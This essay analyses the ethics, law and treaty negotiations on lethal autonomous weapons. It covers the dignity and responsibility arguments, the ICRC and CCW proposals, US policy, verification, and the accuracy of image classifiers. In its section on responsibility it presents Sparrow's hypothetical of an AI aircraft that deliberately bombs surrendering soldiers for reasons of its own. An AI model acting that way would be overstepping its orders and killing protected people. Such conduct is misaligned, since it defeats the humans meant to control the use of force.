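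The paper adds that obeying humanitarian law is necessary but not enough, because an army could obey it and still have no right to delegate lethal force. RIIAL's *Santa Sede* says the paper relies here on the Martens clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people under the "public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. This argument directly answers Schmitt and Thurnher, whose defence shows at most that no existing rule forbids these weapons as such.

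But armies have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. Gunners shelling a wood from 20 kilometres away don't know who is in it, and neither does a bomber crew at 9,000 metres. If a death lacks dignity whenever nobody considered the victim individually, then most artillery deaths lack it too, and the argument counts against most of modern warfare as well as autonomous weapons.

Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunners chose that wood at that hour, and could have asked who was likely to be in it. The munition also selects one man by his outline, while the shell singles nobody out. This difference is real, but it isn't obvious that the shell's victims were shown more respect. The anti-personnel mine is a better comparison for the defenders, since the victim's footstep sets it off and most states have banned it. But they banned it mainly because mines go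 on maiming civilians for decades, so the ban is weak evidence that such killing violates dignity.

A soldier with a rifle can refuse to shoot. The poet Robert Graves, an officer in the First World War, once looked through his telescopic sight and saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he gave the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man. Graves's reluctance did not save the German, but Graves had looked at him and found a reason not to kill him. Artillery had already removed that opportunity from most of the fighting, and autonomous weapons that target people would remove it from some of the rest.

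Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, offers a more defensible version in "Robots and Respect", which he discussed in an interview with Ethics & International Affairs (2016). His premise is that even enemies owe each other some acknowledgement as persons, though he allows that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Armies forbid mutilating corpses, for example, because of the disrespect it expresses, even though it hurts nobody. Killing by machine could be wrong for the same reason, even if killing with an artillery shell is not. The comparison with artillery doesn't refute this argument, but the argument now depends on attitudes that could change as people get used to the weapons.

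The dignity argument also leaves open how many additional deaths are acceptable to protect dignity. Suppose soldiers clearing a village would kill six civilians by mistake and machines would kill four. Anyone who forbids the machines accepts two more deaths, and a villager who didn't know whether she would be among the dead would probably prefer the machines. Supporters of a ban can reply that the law sometimes puts a principle above saving the most lives, since armies may not shoot prisoners even when guarding them leads to more deaths. But that precedent doesn't show that protecting dignity justifies the additional deaths in this case.

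### Judgement that no menu contains

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and longtime campaigner against these weapons, distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one in applying the proportionality rule. The easy problem is to find the weapon and aiming point that do the least harm, which the third step of Arkin's governor is meant to do. The hard problem is to decide whether destroying the target is worth any civilian deaths at all. Sharkey argues that a programmer cannot encode this decision because no metric exists for it.

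At minute nineteen, say, three farm workers are standing beside the launcher. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, a commander might reasonably accept the risk to them. If it has run out of rockets and its army is retreating, he probably shouldn't. The heat camera shows the same picture in both cases, and none of the four preset options covers a launcher that no longer matters. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that the legal standard is the judgement of a reasonable commander, and that nobody could program a machine in advance for every situation a commander might face.

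This objection may be that software is too crude to make the assessment, which is a claim about errors that better software could refute. Omand now thinks that AI can weigh civilian deaths. The objection may also be that the law requires a person's judgement, which even a well-calibrated substitute doesn't supply. The Holy See takes this second view, arguing in its paper that proportionality requires interpretation, good faith and prudence, which it regards as uniquely human virtues.

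Supporters reply that the commander makes the judgement before launch. All attacks involve some delay between the decision and the explosion, and an attack's legality depends only on what the attacker expected when deciding. The limits on civilian harm that Schmitt and Thurnher propose are one form of this advance judgement.

Whether this works depends on how much can vary inside the box. Suppose a launcher could turn up in any of ten equally likely places, nine of them empty fields and one a farmyard where an attack would kill ten civilians. The staff would accept up to two civilian deaths for a launcher. The expected harm is 0.1 × 10 = 1 death, so they would approve the launch. Yet one time in ten the weapon would kill ten people for one launcher, which the staff would have refused if they had known the launcher was there. They can mark a farmyard they know about as off limits, but they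 can't plan in this way for a family who stop their car beside the wood at minute eighteen.

The reply therefore works for a small area and a short time, such as one wood for five minutes, where conditions can't differ much from the average, but it weakens as the area and time grow. Nobody is watching when the family arrives, so there is also nobody to carry out the legal duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

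### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It has reasons for doing so. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. His argument runs as follows:

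1. An army fights justly only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths that occur in the war.
2. It is unfair to hold the programmers responsible, because they designed the system to act in ways that they could not predict, and the army knew this when it took the system into service.
3. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible, because the commander's orders did not determine what the system attacked.
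4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is available, so it is wrong to send such a system to war.

The premise that programmers cannot fairly be blamed holds only if they were careful. If the developers of the hypothetical classifier trained it on pictures of launchers beside woods and never tested it on open ground, they were negligent, and a court or an inquiry could fairly blame them. Sparrow can accept this, since his argument needs only some cases where everyone did their job properly.

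Most of the dispute is about the commander's responsibility. Sparrow, quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), grants that an army can insist on the officer's responsibility, but says that officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers that the military chain of command already solves this problem by dividing responsibility among people at different levels. Officials might answer for buying the munition, the staff for setting the box and the pass mark, and the commander for the launch.

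The legal doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to machines. It makes commanders guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch objected in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that a machine can't commit a crime, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. It has also described obstacles to convicting operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand. A court could still convict a commander directly for launching a weapon that he knew would strike civilians indiscriminately. Schulzke's reply therefore works best when someone in the chain of command made a bad decision.

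Another reply to Sparrow is that the commander accepted a known risk. If the invented munition's score were a true probability, a hundred attacks at exactly 0.90 would produce about ten wrong strikes. The commander wouldn't know which ten, but people hold gunners responsible for firing even though gunners don't know which shells will fall wide. He also chose the area, the window and whether to launch, so "no control" is an exaggeration. This reply seems to succeed for a frozen classifier working in conditions like those of its tests.

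If a weapon kills someone by mistake because its real error rate is far higher than the tests indicated, and nobody had reason to suspect this, perhaps no one is to blame. The same is true when an aircraft crashes because of a flaw that no inspection could have found. If Sparrow's first premise requires someone to blame for every such death, it rules out war with any complicated machine. If it requires only that someone investigate, explain and compensate, an army and its government can do that.

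Sparrow would say that the bombing of the column in his example is no accident, because the machine had reasons for it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies that his argument relies on an incoherent category, machines that make genuine decisions but bear no responsibility for them. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers, who act for themselves although adults would be wrong to blame them fully, suggests that the category is coherent. The invented munition doesn't belong in it, because it computes a score and works through four lines that people wrote. A weapon that devised its own plans from a general order would come closer.

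Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose closing the responsibility gap by giving someone a prestigious office in exchange for accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the system does. This guarantees that someone is accountable, and an officer who might go to prison for a bad strike would read the test results closely. But a promise to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, and punishing an officer who took every precaution looks like scapegoating. A junior officer under orders may also have little freedom to decline the role.

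Hardly anyone in this debate wants to put the machine on trial. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the difficulty of punishing a machine the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Under the CCW's 2019 guiding principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. Member states reaffirmed these principles in 2021, including the requirement that people bear responsibility "at all times", according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

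That text stops a government from blaming its munition, but it doesn't identify the person who must answer, and Sparrow could read it as a demand that no one can meet with these weapons. In its paper, the Holy See is more specific. It wants those who design, train, authorise and use the technology to answer for it, with documented roles, system records and operating logs. Both oppose the weapons, but the Holy See assumes that people can assign responsibility if they keep good enough records, which is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's conclusion.

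A milder version of the argument survives all these replies, which is that someone may well be responsible for a wrong strike without anyone being able to prove it. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC warned in a joint appeal in August 2026 that responsibility for errors and breaches is becoming harder to establish. An investigator may have to determine whether the training pictures, the pass mark or the box was at fault, while several organisations each blame another.

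### What opponents want states to ban

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said before the November conference that no machine should ever be able to decide who lives and who dies. He asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and systems whose functions and effects people cannot fully understand, predict, explain or control (News, *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late*, 2026). He also opposes autonomous weapons in policing, including less lethal ones, because a machine can't assess whether force is necessary or whether gentler means would be enough.

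Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped found in 2013, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. When the conference postponed a decision on binding rules, the coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", A News reported.

The Holy See asks for a moratorium on developing and using these weapons while states negotiate a binding instrument. The instrument would ban some systems and regulate the others, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). The ban would cover systems that target human beings "or whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

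These demands would affect the original munition, which hunts launchers, in different ways. A ban on targeting people wouldn't cover it, although the launcher's crew would die. Türk's other category probably would cover it, because nobody can fully explain how an image classifier reaches its score. It is more debatable whether the munition would meet a requirement for "meaningful" control. The Holy See's clause on accidental casualties would rule out using the munition over farmland, and perhaps almost any explosive weapon that selects its own targets where people live.

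The dignity argument gives the most support to a ban on targeting people, but under such a ban an army could still set "motorcycle" as its target profile and kill riders without ever formally targeting a person. To prevent this, a treaty would have to cover objects that serve as stand-ins for the people on or inside them. The arguments from judgement and responsibility apply to attacks on launchers as well as on people, but as the replies to them show, they mainly concern weapons that operate over wide areas or for long periods, or whose software is unpredictable. They therefore support limits on autonomous weapons more readily than a ban on all of them.

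It is uncertain whether any army has already let a machine decide to kill. The joint appeal described the world as "dangerously close" to a moral red line, the autonomous targeting of humans by machines (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). That month, experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Bakhmut swarm would be such a use if the drone maker's account is true. Türk said he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians, but Associated Press of Pakistan's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* treats the claim as an allegation.

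Some of the evidence opponents cite is about drones in general. In June 2026 Türk told the Human Rights Council that drone strikes in Sudan had killed more than 1,000 civilians between January and May (The Straits Times, *Robot weapons must not become ‘licence for atrocity crimes’*). That figure is not evidence that the drones chose their own targets, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover piloted strikes.

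A ban would also be a military disadvantage, most clearly when the enemy jams communications. The Holy See wants human control to continue even when communications deteriorate. If the enemy cut the radio link at minute eighteen, the munition would have to return or destroy itself, and the launcher at the edge of the wood could go on firing. Anyone who holds that only a person may decide to kill has to accept that outcome, including the deaths that the launcher's next rockets may cause.

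## The case for allowing some of these weapons within limits

Supporters of the middle position think "autonomous weapon" is too broad a category to permit or forbid as a whole. It includes both a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a drone that searches a city for vehicles, and the drone is far more dangerous to civilians. They think the danger depends on what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and that people can limit all four before launch. They would let a munition keep hunting a launcher after the enemy cut its radio link, but only where people had already made a wrong strike unlikely and limited the harm one would cause.

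### Target, place, time and number

Limiting the type of target reduces the number of harmless things that can be mistaken for one. The ship's gun in the earlier example fires only at fast objects heading almost straight for the ship, and few things other than missiles do that. Identifying truck-mounted rocket launchers in a city is much harder for a drone, because from above a fire engine with its ladder half raised looks rather like a launcher, and so may a mobile crane or a lorry loaded with pipes. The launcher's crew also has good reason to disguise it as an ordinary lorry.

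Limiting where a weapon can be used keeps it away from bystanders and objects that resemble its targets. A crew at sea can often account for every ship and aircraft within radar range, and the wreckage of a missile mostly falls into the water. Limiting only the type of target would not protect bystanders in a city, where a drone may identify a launcher correctly and still kill the family in the flat above it.

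Time matters because the staff's knowledge of an area starts going out of date once the weapon takes off. Suppose a curfew keeps a street empty until six in the morning. A drone that takes off at half past five and searches for twenty minutes will search an empty street, but one that searches for three hours will still be there when children walk to school. The ship's crew can switch the gun to automatic when they expect missiles, and switch it off when their own helicopter returns. Time limits were used as early as 1907, when a convention signed at The Hague forbade navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving the navy's control.

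A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from an error that many weapons share, though it doesn't make any single attack more accurate. Suppose an army sends twenty drones over a city, and each has a 5 per cent chance of striking the wrong vehicle, so the army should expect one wrong strike on average. If the errors were unrelated, five or more would happen in only about one in 400 such operations. But all twenty drones run the same software, and one city in twenty might have a model of fire engine that the classifier always mistakes for a launcher. The average would still be one wrong strike per city, but the drones would destroy twenty fire engines in one city and none in the other nineteen. If the army had to stop after three attacks and check what it had hit, it would destroy three fire engines there instead of twenty.

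The ship's gun can work within all four limits and lose little effectiveness. An army could also make the city drone much safer by confining it to one railway yard for ten minutes and allowing it one attack on a tank. But the drone would then miss most of the launchers that come out of hiding after it takes off, which were the best reason for letting a machine choose targets. However, the ICRC (2026) sees a recent trend towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what, armed forces may use such weapons.

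### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) turns this position into treaty language. The paper, from August, supports the expert group's July draft as a basis for negotiations and asks states to strengthen it. Its central rules are:

1. Prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate their effects in an attack and limit those effects as humanitarian law requires.
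2. Prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people.
3. Restrict all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

The July draft already contained the first rule, in paragraph 32. The test applies to a weapon in particular circumstances, so the same munition might pass over a desert and fail over a town. The ICRC reads the rule together with another paragraph, which requires the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A weapon that rewrote its own target profile during flight would probably fail the test almost anywhere.

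The second rule, which would be new, covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person and weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted words also appear in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of breaking the law. They might attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC adds that armed groups and criminals might acquire them, and so might police forces, which human rights law allows to use force only as a last resort.

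The third rule depends on the legal reason an object counts as a military objective, which can be its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, missiles, military radars and warships qualify by nature. A bus qualifies by use while it carries soldiers, but in an example from the ICRC, the bus has gone back to carrying civilians by the time of the strike. A classifier could recognise that bus perfectly and the attack would still be unlawful. Cameras show what an object is much better than how it is being used.

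Together, the second and third rules would close most of the motorcycle loophole in a ban on targeting people. An army that set "motorcycle" as its target profile would break the third rule, because a motorcycle isn't a military objective by nature, even if many soldiers ride them. The original munition would meet that rule, because a rocket launcher is a military objective by nature. However, the ICRC claims only that the risk of hitting a protected object is "significantly lower" for such targets.

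The third rule would also forbid some attacks that are lawful now, such as an autonomous strike on a house that the enemy has turned into a headquarters. Schmitt and Thurnher's complaint about bans applies to that part of the proposal. The ICRC accepts the added restriction because it wants the text to do more than restate existing law. People who oppose all killing by machines object that the proposal allows too much, since a machine could still kill a tank's crew. The proposal makes most sense as a way to reduce wrongful deaths, and it doesn't fully answer the dignity argument.

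### What the expert group agreed in September

The group's 128 member countries adopted their text on the night of 4 September 2026. A week later, the chair presented it to a preparatory meeting. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, the chair said the text describes the weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies, sets out prohibitions, requires human judgement and control, and includes measures on testing, risk and accountability.

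The December 2025 draft under negotiation in the GGE on LAWS, the expert group, would require states to apply the same four limits, on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. States would also have to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in good time, or that it could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Without human intervention, a weapon could not "significantly" change its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning. States would have to confine each weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

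The draft kept the rule on anticipating effects and added detail around it. The December version required people to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but did not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. The July draft required all four. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in humanitarian law. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of 3 September, the chair said he had kept the paragraph and clarified what the terms meant. He had also softened it slightly, so that people must be able to understand a weapon, because nobody can guarantee that they do.

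It is less clear whether the wording on scale and deactivation changed. On 3 September the chair described several changes to the control measures as stylistic and did not mention any to deactivation. But delegations discussed those paragraphs in informal talks that evening, and according to the United Nations, Austria later complained that a few states had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The December wording is therefore a guide to these two measures, but it may differ from what states adopted.

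For weapons that learn during use, the chair made "material" the standard term for changes that matter, because he thought words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Its effect still depends largely on how armies interpret it. If the invented munition enlarged its own search box, the change would clearly be material. If it lowered its pass mark from 0.90 to 0.85 because wet roads had made launchers harder to recognise, an engineer might call that tuning. Yet by the earlier formula, the lower mark implies that a wrong strike is only about six times as bad as a correct one is good, whereas the commander had accepted a ratio of nine. According to the United Nations, Turkey stated that the clause on mission parameters leaves room for autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has already authorised.

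By July the draft had lost December's restriction to military objects, which the ICRC's third rule would restore in a stricter form. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, and that "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Without that paragraph, the elements do less to stop such weapons from spreading before anyone uses them.

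The word "control" also nearly disappeared. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The chair and Turkey both mentioned control when describing the September text, so the American wording evidently did not replace it. Turkey added that the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under that reading, the munition could keep searching after it lost its radio link.

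### The American review

The American policy, Directive 3000.09, relies mainly on procedure and contains no list of forbidden targets. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them.

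The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will break off or request an operator's input. They also examine the safeguards against unintended attacks, testing under realistic conditions, and the legal review.

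The directive exempts some weapons from the review, including defences that protect a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they target objects instead of people. Phalanx wouldn't need the review when used in this way, but the city drone would. This follows the same reasoning as the four limits. However, the reviewers may approve the drone, or even a weapon that targets people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive all but the legal part of the review if the military need is urgent.

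Unlike the CCW elements, the directive gives named officials the power to refuse a particular weapon. It is also easier to undo, since a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking any other country. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then issued a memo in January 2026 on speeding up the Pentagon's use of AI. The department conducts the reviews internally, so outsiders can't easily tell how often officials refuse a weapon.

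### Not reliable enough yet

Some AI developers propose a limit that could later be lifted. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, prohibits Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. Early in 2026 the Defense Department pressed the company to change those terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement quoted by Varella that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers does not exist today.

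The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Varella, who campaigns for a treaty, calls this retaliation. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Under the reported contract, OpenAI's AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Unlike Anthropic's restriction, this one depends partly on the department's policy and could shrink if the department changed it.

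The department's side has a reasonable case. A supplier that can veto a lawful use of its product has a say in military operations that no voter gave it, and commanders can't plan around terms that a company might change. Someone could accept all this and still share Amodei's doubts about the technology. Varella also cites five academics who don't want companies to be the last barrier against unreasonable government demands and think the law should set a higher standard for everyone.

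Amodei's objection, as quoted, is to the reliability of present systems, so better systems could answer it. The Holy See's objection doesn't depend on reliability. Amodei's claim also concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems such as Claude that can follow instructions in ordinary language. It doesn't show that the written rule in a ship's gun or a narrow image classifier is unreliable. A commander might be able to convey an order more precisely to a general model than through a menu of five target types, but the model could also misinterpret the order in ways nobody had thought to test. A temporary limit requires somebody to decide when a system has become reliable enough, and the company that sells the system and the armed forces that want it both have an interest in that decision.

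### The vote and the November conference

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* reports that 163 states voted in favour, five voted against and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December, but an Assembly resolution can't force the CCW to negotiate. The CCW decides by consensus, so one of the five opposing states could block negotiations there.

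Before the November conference, the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted one year, The Straits Times reported. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries that favoured a binding instrument and more than 70 that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. After five days, the conference gave the expert group two years. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

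The group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said that a binding outcome was "still open; it's not closed", Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The conference settled on a timetable between the two proposals but postponed the harder dispute until 2028, when any member will still be able to block a treaty.

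### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It regarded human control as important but wanted each state to choose the form, according to the United Nations. Turkey said the references to control in the September text create no new legal standard. On this view, a commander who sends an unpredictable drone over a city is already breaking the law, so a treaty forbidding it would add nothing of substance. The United States argued in November, on humanitarian grounds, that a longer list of prohibitions may also outlaw weapons that later turn out to spare civilians.

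The ICRC agrees that humanitarian law already restricts these weapons but says the law "does not provide all the answers". It says it does not want to ban all of them, and that new rules would spare developers legal risk and costly redesigns. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out that no treaty specifically prohibits or comprehensively regulates autonomous weapons. Each government therefore has to work out what the law's general duties require. One army may conclude that a commander can verify targets across 24 square kilometres for forty minutes, and another that 2,400 square kilometres for two days is acceptable. Both could sincerely claim to respect the duty of distinction. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches" for this reason.

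The sceptics seem right that the first ICRC rule adds little new law, since existing law already forbids attacks whose effects an army can't limit. The rule is useful because it makes governments ask, before they use each weapon, whether they can limit its effects. The other two rules would change the law, so critics can't answer them by saying that existing law applies. They have to argue that machines can attack people, or objects that are only sometimes military, without making too many mistakes. According to the United Nations, even the United States said in September that the draft dealt well with the need to identify what is prohibited and regulate the rest. The United States was still concerned about whether the text stated existing law accurately, and its November proposal shows that it didn't want the result to be binding.

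### Could anyone check the limits?

People who want a complete ban worry that armies will ignore limits nobody can see. An inspector can count missiles in a warehouse, but the search box, the time window and the pass mark are numbers in a computer's memory. A munition could be set to search for ten minutes during an inspection and for three hours in a war. Its wreckage may not show whether a person approved the attack. Governments reluctant to accept any treaty can use the same point to argue that an honest state would give up an advantage while a dishonest one kept it.

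If secrecy would make limits on autonomous weapons ineffective, it would make a total ban largely ineffective too. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't may be identical except for a few lines of code, which a government could change overnight.

Some limits leave physical evidence. A munition with fuel for twenty minutes can't search for three hours, and one with a single warhead can't attack ten vehicles. The CCW has set technical limits that engineers can test before. Its 1996 rules on mines require that no more than 10 per cent of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. The convention's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, but states can have their own reasons to respect such limits. For example, no army wants its munitions to leave their assigned area and fly over its own troops.

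A treaty could rely on records to check limits that exist only in software. The weapon or its ground station would log the box, the time window, the pass mark and any human approval. The army would keep each log secret but deposit a short digital fingerprint of it with an international body. If a strike later killed civilians, investigators could ask for the log and recompute its fingerprint, which would not match the deposited one if the log had been altered. The logs could also carry serial numbers, so that a missing log would leave a gap in the sequence.

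This would catch an army that rewrote its records after a bad strike, but would be much less useful against one that built its weapons to record false data. It would also let a government keep its software secret. Turkey insists that nothing in the September report requires states to share source code or training data, though it also opposes using that report as the basis for a treaty. Investigators would still need access to the site and some cooperation from the army that fired the weapon, and during a war they often can't get either.

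## Can a trained system recognise a lawful target?

Limits on place, time and number reduce what a weapon can destroy by mistake, but they don't determine how often it will make mistakes. For a weapon with an image classifier, that depends partly on how well the classifier distinguishes launchers from other objects, which developers can test. It also depends on how many other objects are on the battlefield, which can easily matter more.

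### From a picture to a score

The invented munition's classifier reduces each picture to one number, *z*, which is large and positive if the picture resembles the launchers in the training set, and negative if it resembles the pictures without launchers. The formula *s* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1. A *z* of 0 becomes a score of 0.50, 2.2 becomes 0.90 and 4.6 becomes 0.99.

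The formula does not make the resulting score a probability, although it looks like one. The training penalty, −ln *s*, keeps shrinking as the score for a launcher rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. Once a network gets nearly every training picture right, the training program can keep lowering the penalty just by making the scores more extreme. The scores then rise even if the network is no more accurate on new pictures.

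Engineers call a classifier calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, gives the example of predictions scored 0.8 that are correct about 80 per cent of the time. To check this, engineers can count how many of the test pictures scored near 0.8 show launchers. If only 60 per cent do, they can add a correction that turns 0.8 into 0.6. But the correction is only reliable for pictures like the ones they tested.

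### The same system in two places

The detection rate, *d*, is the share of real targets that a system flags. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of everything else that it flags. A commander also needs to know what share of the alarms are correct, which depends on the share *b* of all the vehicles that are targets:

share of alarms that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in a city are military. A trained system detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the civilian ones. It raises 19 correct alarms and about 29 false ones, so only 39 per cent of its alarms are correct. A weapon that attacked on every alarm would hit more civilian vehicles than military ones.

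If the 20 military vehicles are instead on a road with only 20 other vehicles, the same system still raises 19 correct alarms but, on average, only 0.6 false ones. About 97 per cent of its alarms are then correct.

| Military share of all vehicles | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 50 (the city) | 39% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 2 (the road) | 97% |

A manufacturer who tested the system on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles could honestly report the 97 per cent. To make even 90 per cent of its military identifications correct in the city, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 3 per cent to about 0.2 per cent without losing any detections. It is usually easier to limit the weapon to places where a larger share of the vehicles are military.

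The share of vehicles that are military also changes during a battle. If refugees start driving down the road, a larger share of the alarms will be false. The same happens as the weapons destroy their targets. Once they have destroyed 15 of the 20 military vehicles in the city, only about 14 per cent of new alarms will be correct, so an army that judged the weapon by its early results would overestimate its accuracy later in the battle.

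The invented munition requires a candidate to pass in eight of ten consecutive frames. This gives limited protection against mistakes, because ten frames cover only a third of a second at thirty frames a second. A lorry loaded with pipes looks much the same in all of them, so a system that mistakes it for a target in one frame will probably do so in the others.

Base rates also change what a score means. Suppose half the pictures in the calibration test showed launchers, and nine in ten of the pictures scored 0.90 did show one. In a place where one vehicle in fifty is a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score gives odds of 9 to 49, or a 16 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher. A commander who wanted a 90 per cent chance there would need a pass mark of about 0.998. This applies to people too, so a human observer with the same two error rates would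 raise just as many false alarms in the city.

### When the battlefield differs from the training pictures

The two error rates, treated as fixed so far, also change from place to place. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives after deployment. For aerial pictures of vehicles, the causes include weather, street layout, local vehicle types, lighting, resolution and camera angle, according to Fang, Jeon and colleagues in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025).

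The closest published test to the invented munition comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works on defence. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector on thermal images from three collections of drone footage, filmed with cameras that had the same 640 by 512 grid. Their measure, mean average precision, is a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many vehicles a detector finds, how many false ones it reports and how closely it outlines them. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the same three collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection that looked similar, and 25.6 on a fifth filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up.

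Much of the loss on the fifth collection came from unfamiliarity, not just from the difficulty of its pictures. When the team added real heat pictures from the two new collections to the training set, including about a thousand from the low-flying drones, the score on the fifth doubled to 52.3. Developers can therefore repair a good deal of the loss if they can get pictures from the right place, but in a war that place may be behind enemy lines. Artificial heat pictures, which the team generated from ordinary colour photographs, recovered part of the loss.

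Developers who skip that step get poor results. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from military sites in France and Norway. On a more lenient version of the same measure, the best result from the air was 27.1 per cent, from a model they had given extra training on civilian drone footage. On the stricter version, no model reached 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air, meaning those under 32 by 32 pixels. If the invented munition's camera covers a strip 400 metres wide, a ten-metre launcher is 16 pixels long.

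These results probably make military systems look worse than they are. None of the detectors had been trained on military pictures from these sites, and some lost points for leaving a tank's barrel outside the outline, which wouldn't matter to a commander. The study also put tanks and family cars in a single "vehicle" class, so its results can't show how often a detector would confuse them. It concludes that developers still need training pictures from the military setting.

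Accuracy can also vary within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose image classifier on 289 pictures of military vehicles from three public videos of Ukraine. It named the vehicle type correctly 81 per cent of the time in one video, 88 per cent in another and 45 per cent in the third. An average across the three would have hidden the poor result in the third. The sample is small, and the classifier was not trained for this task.

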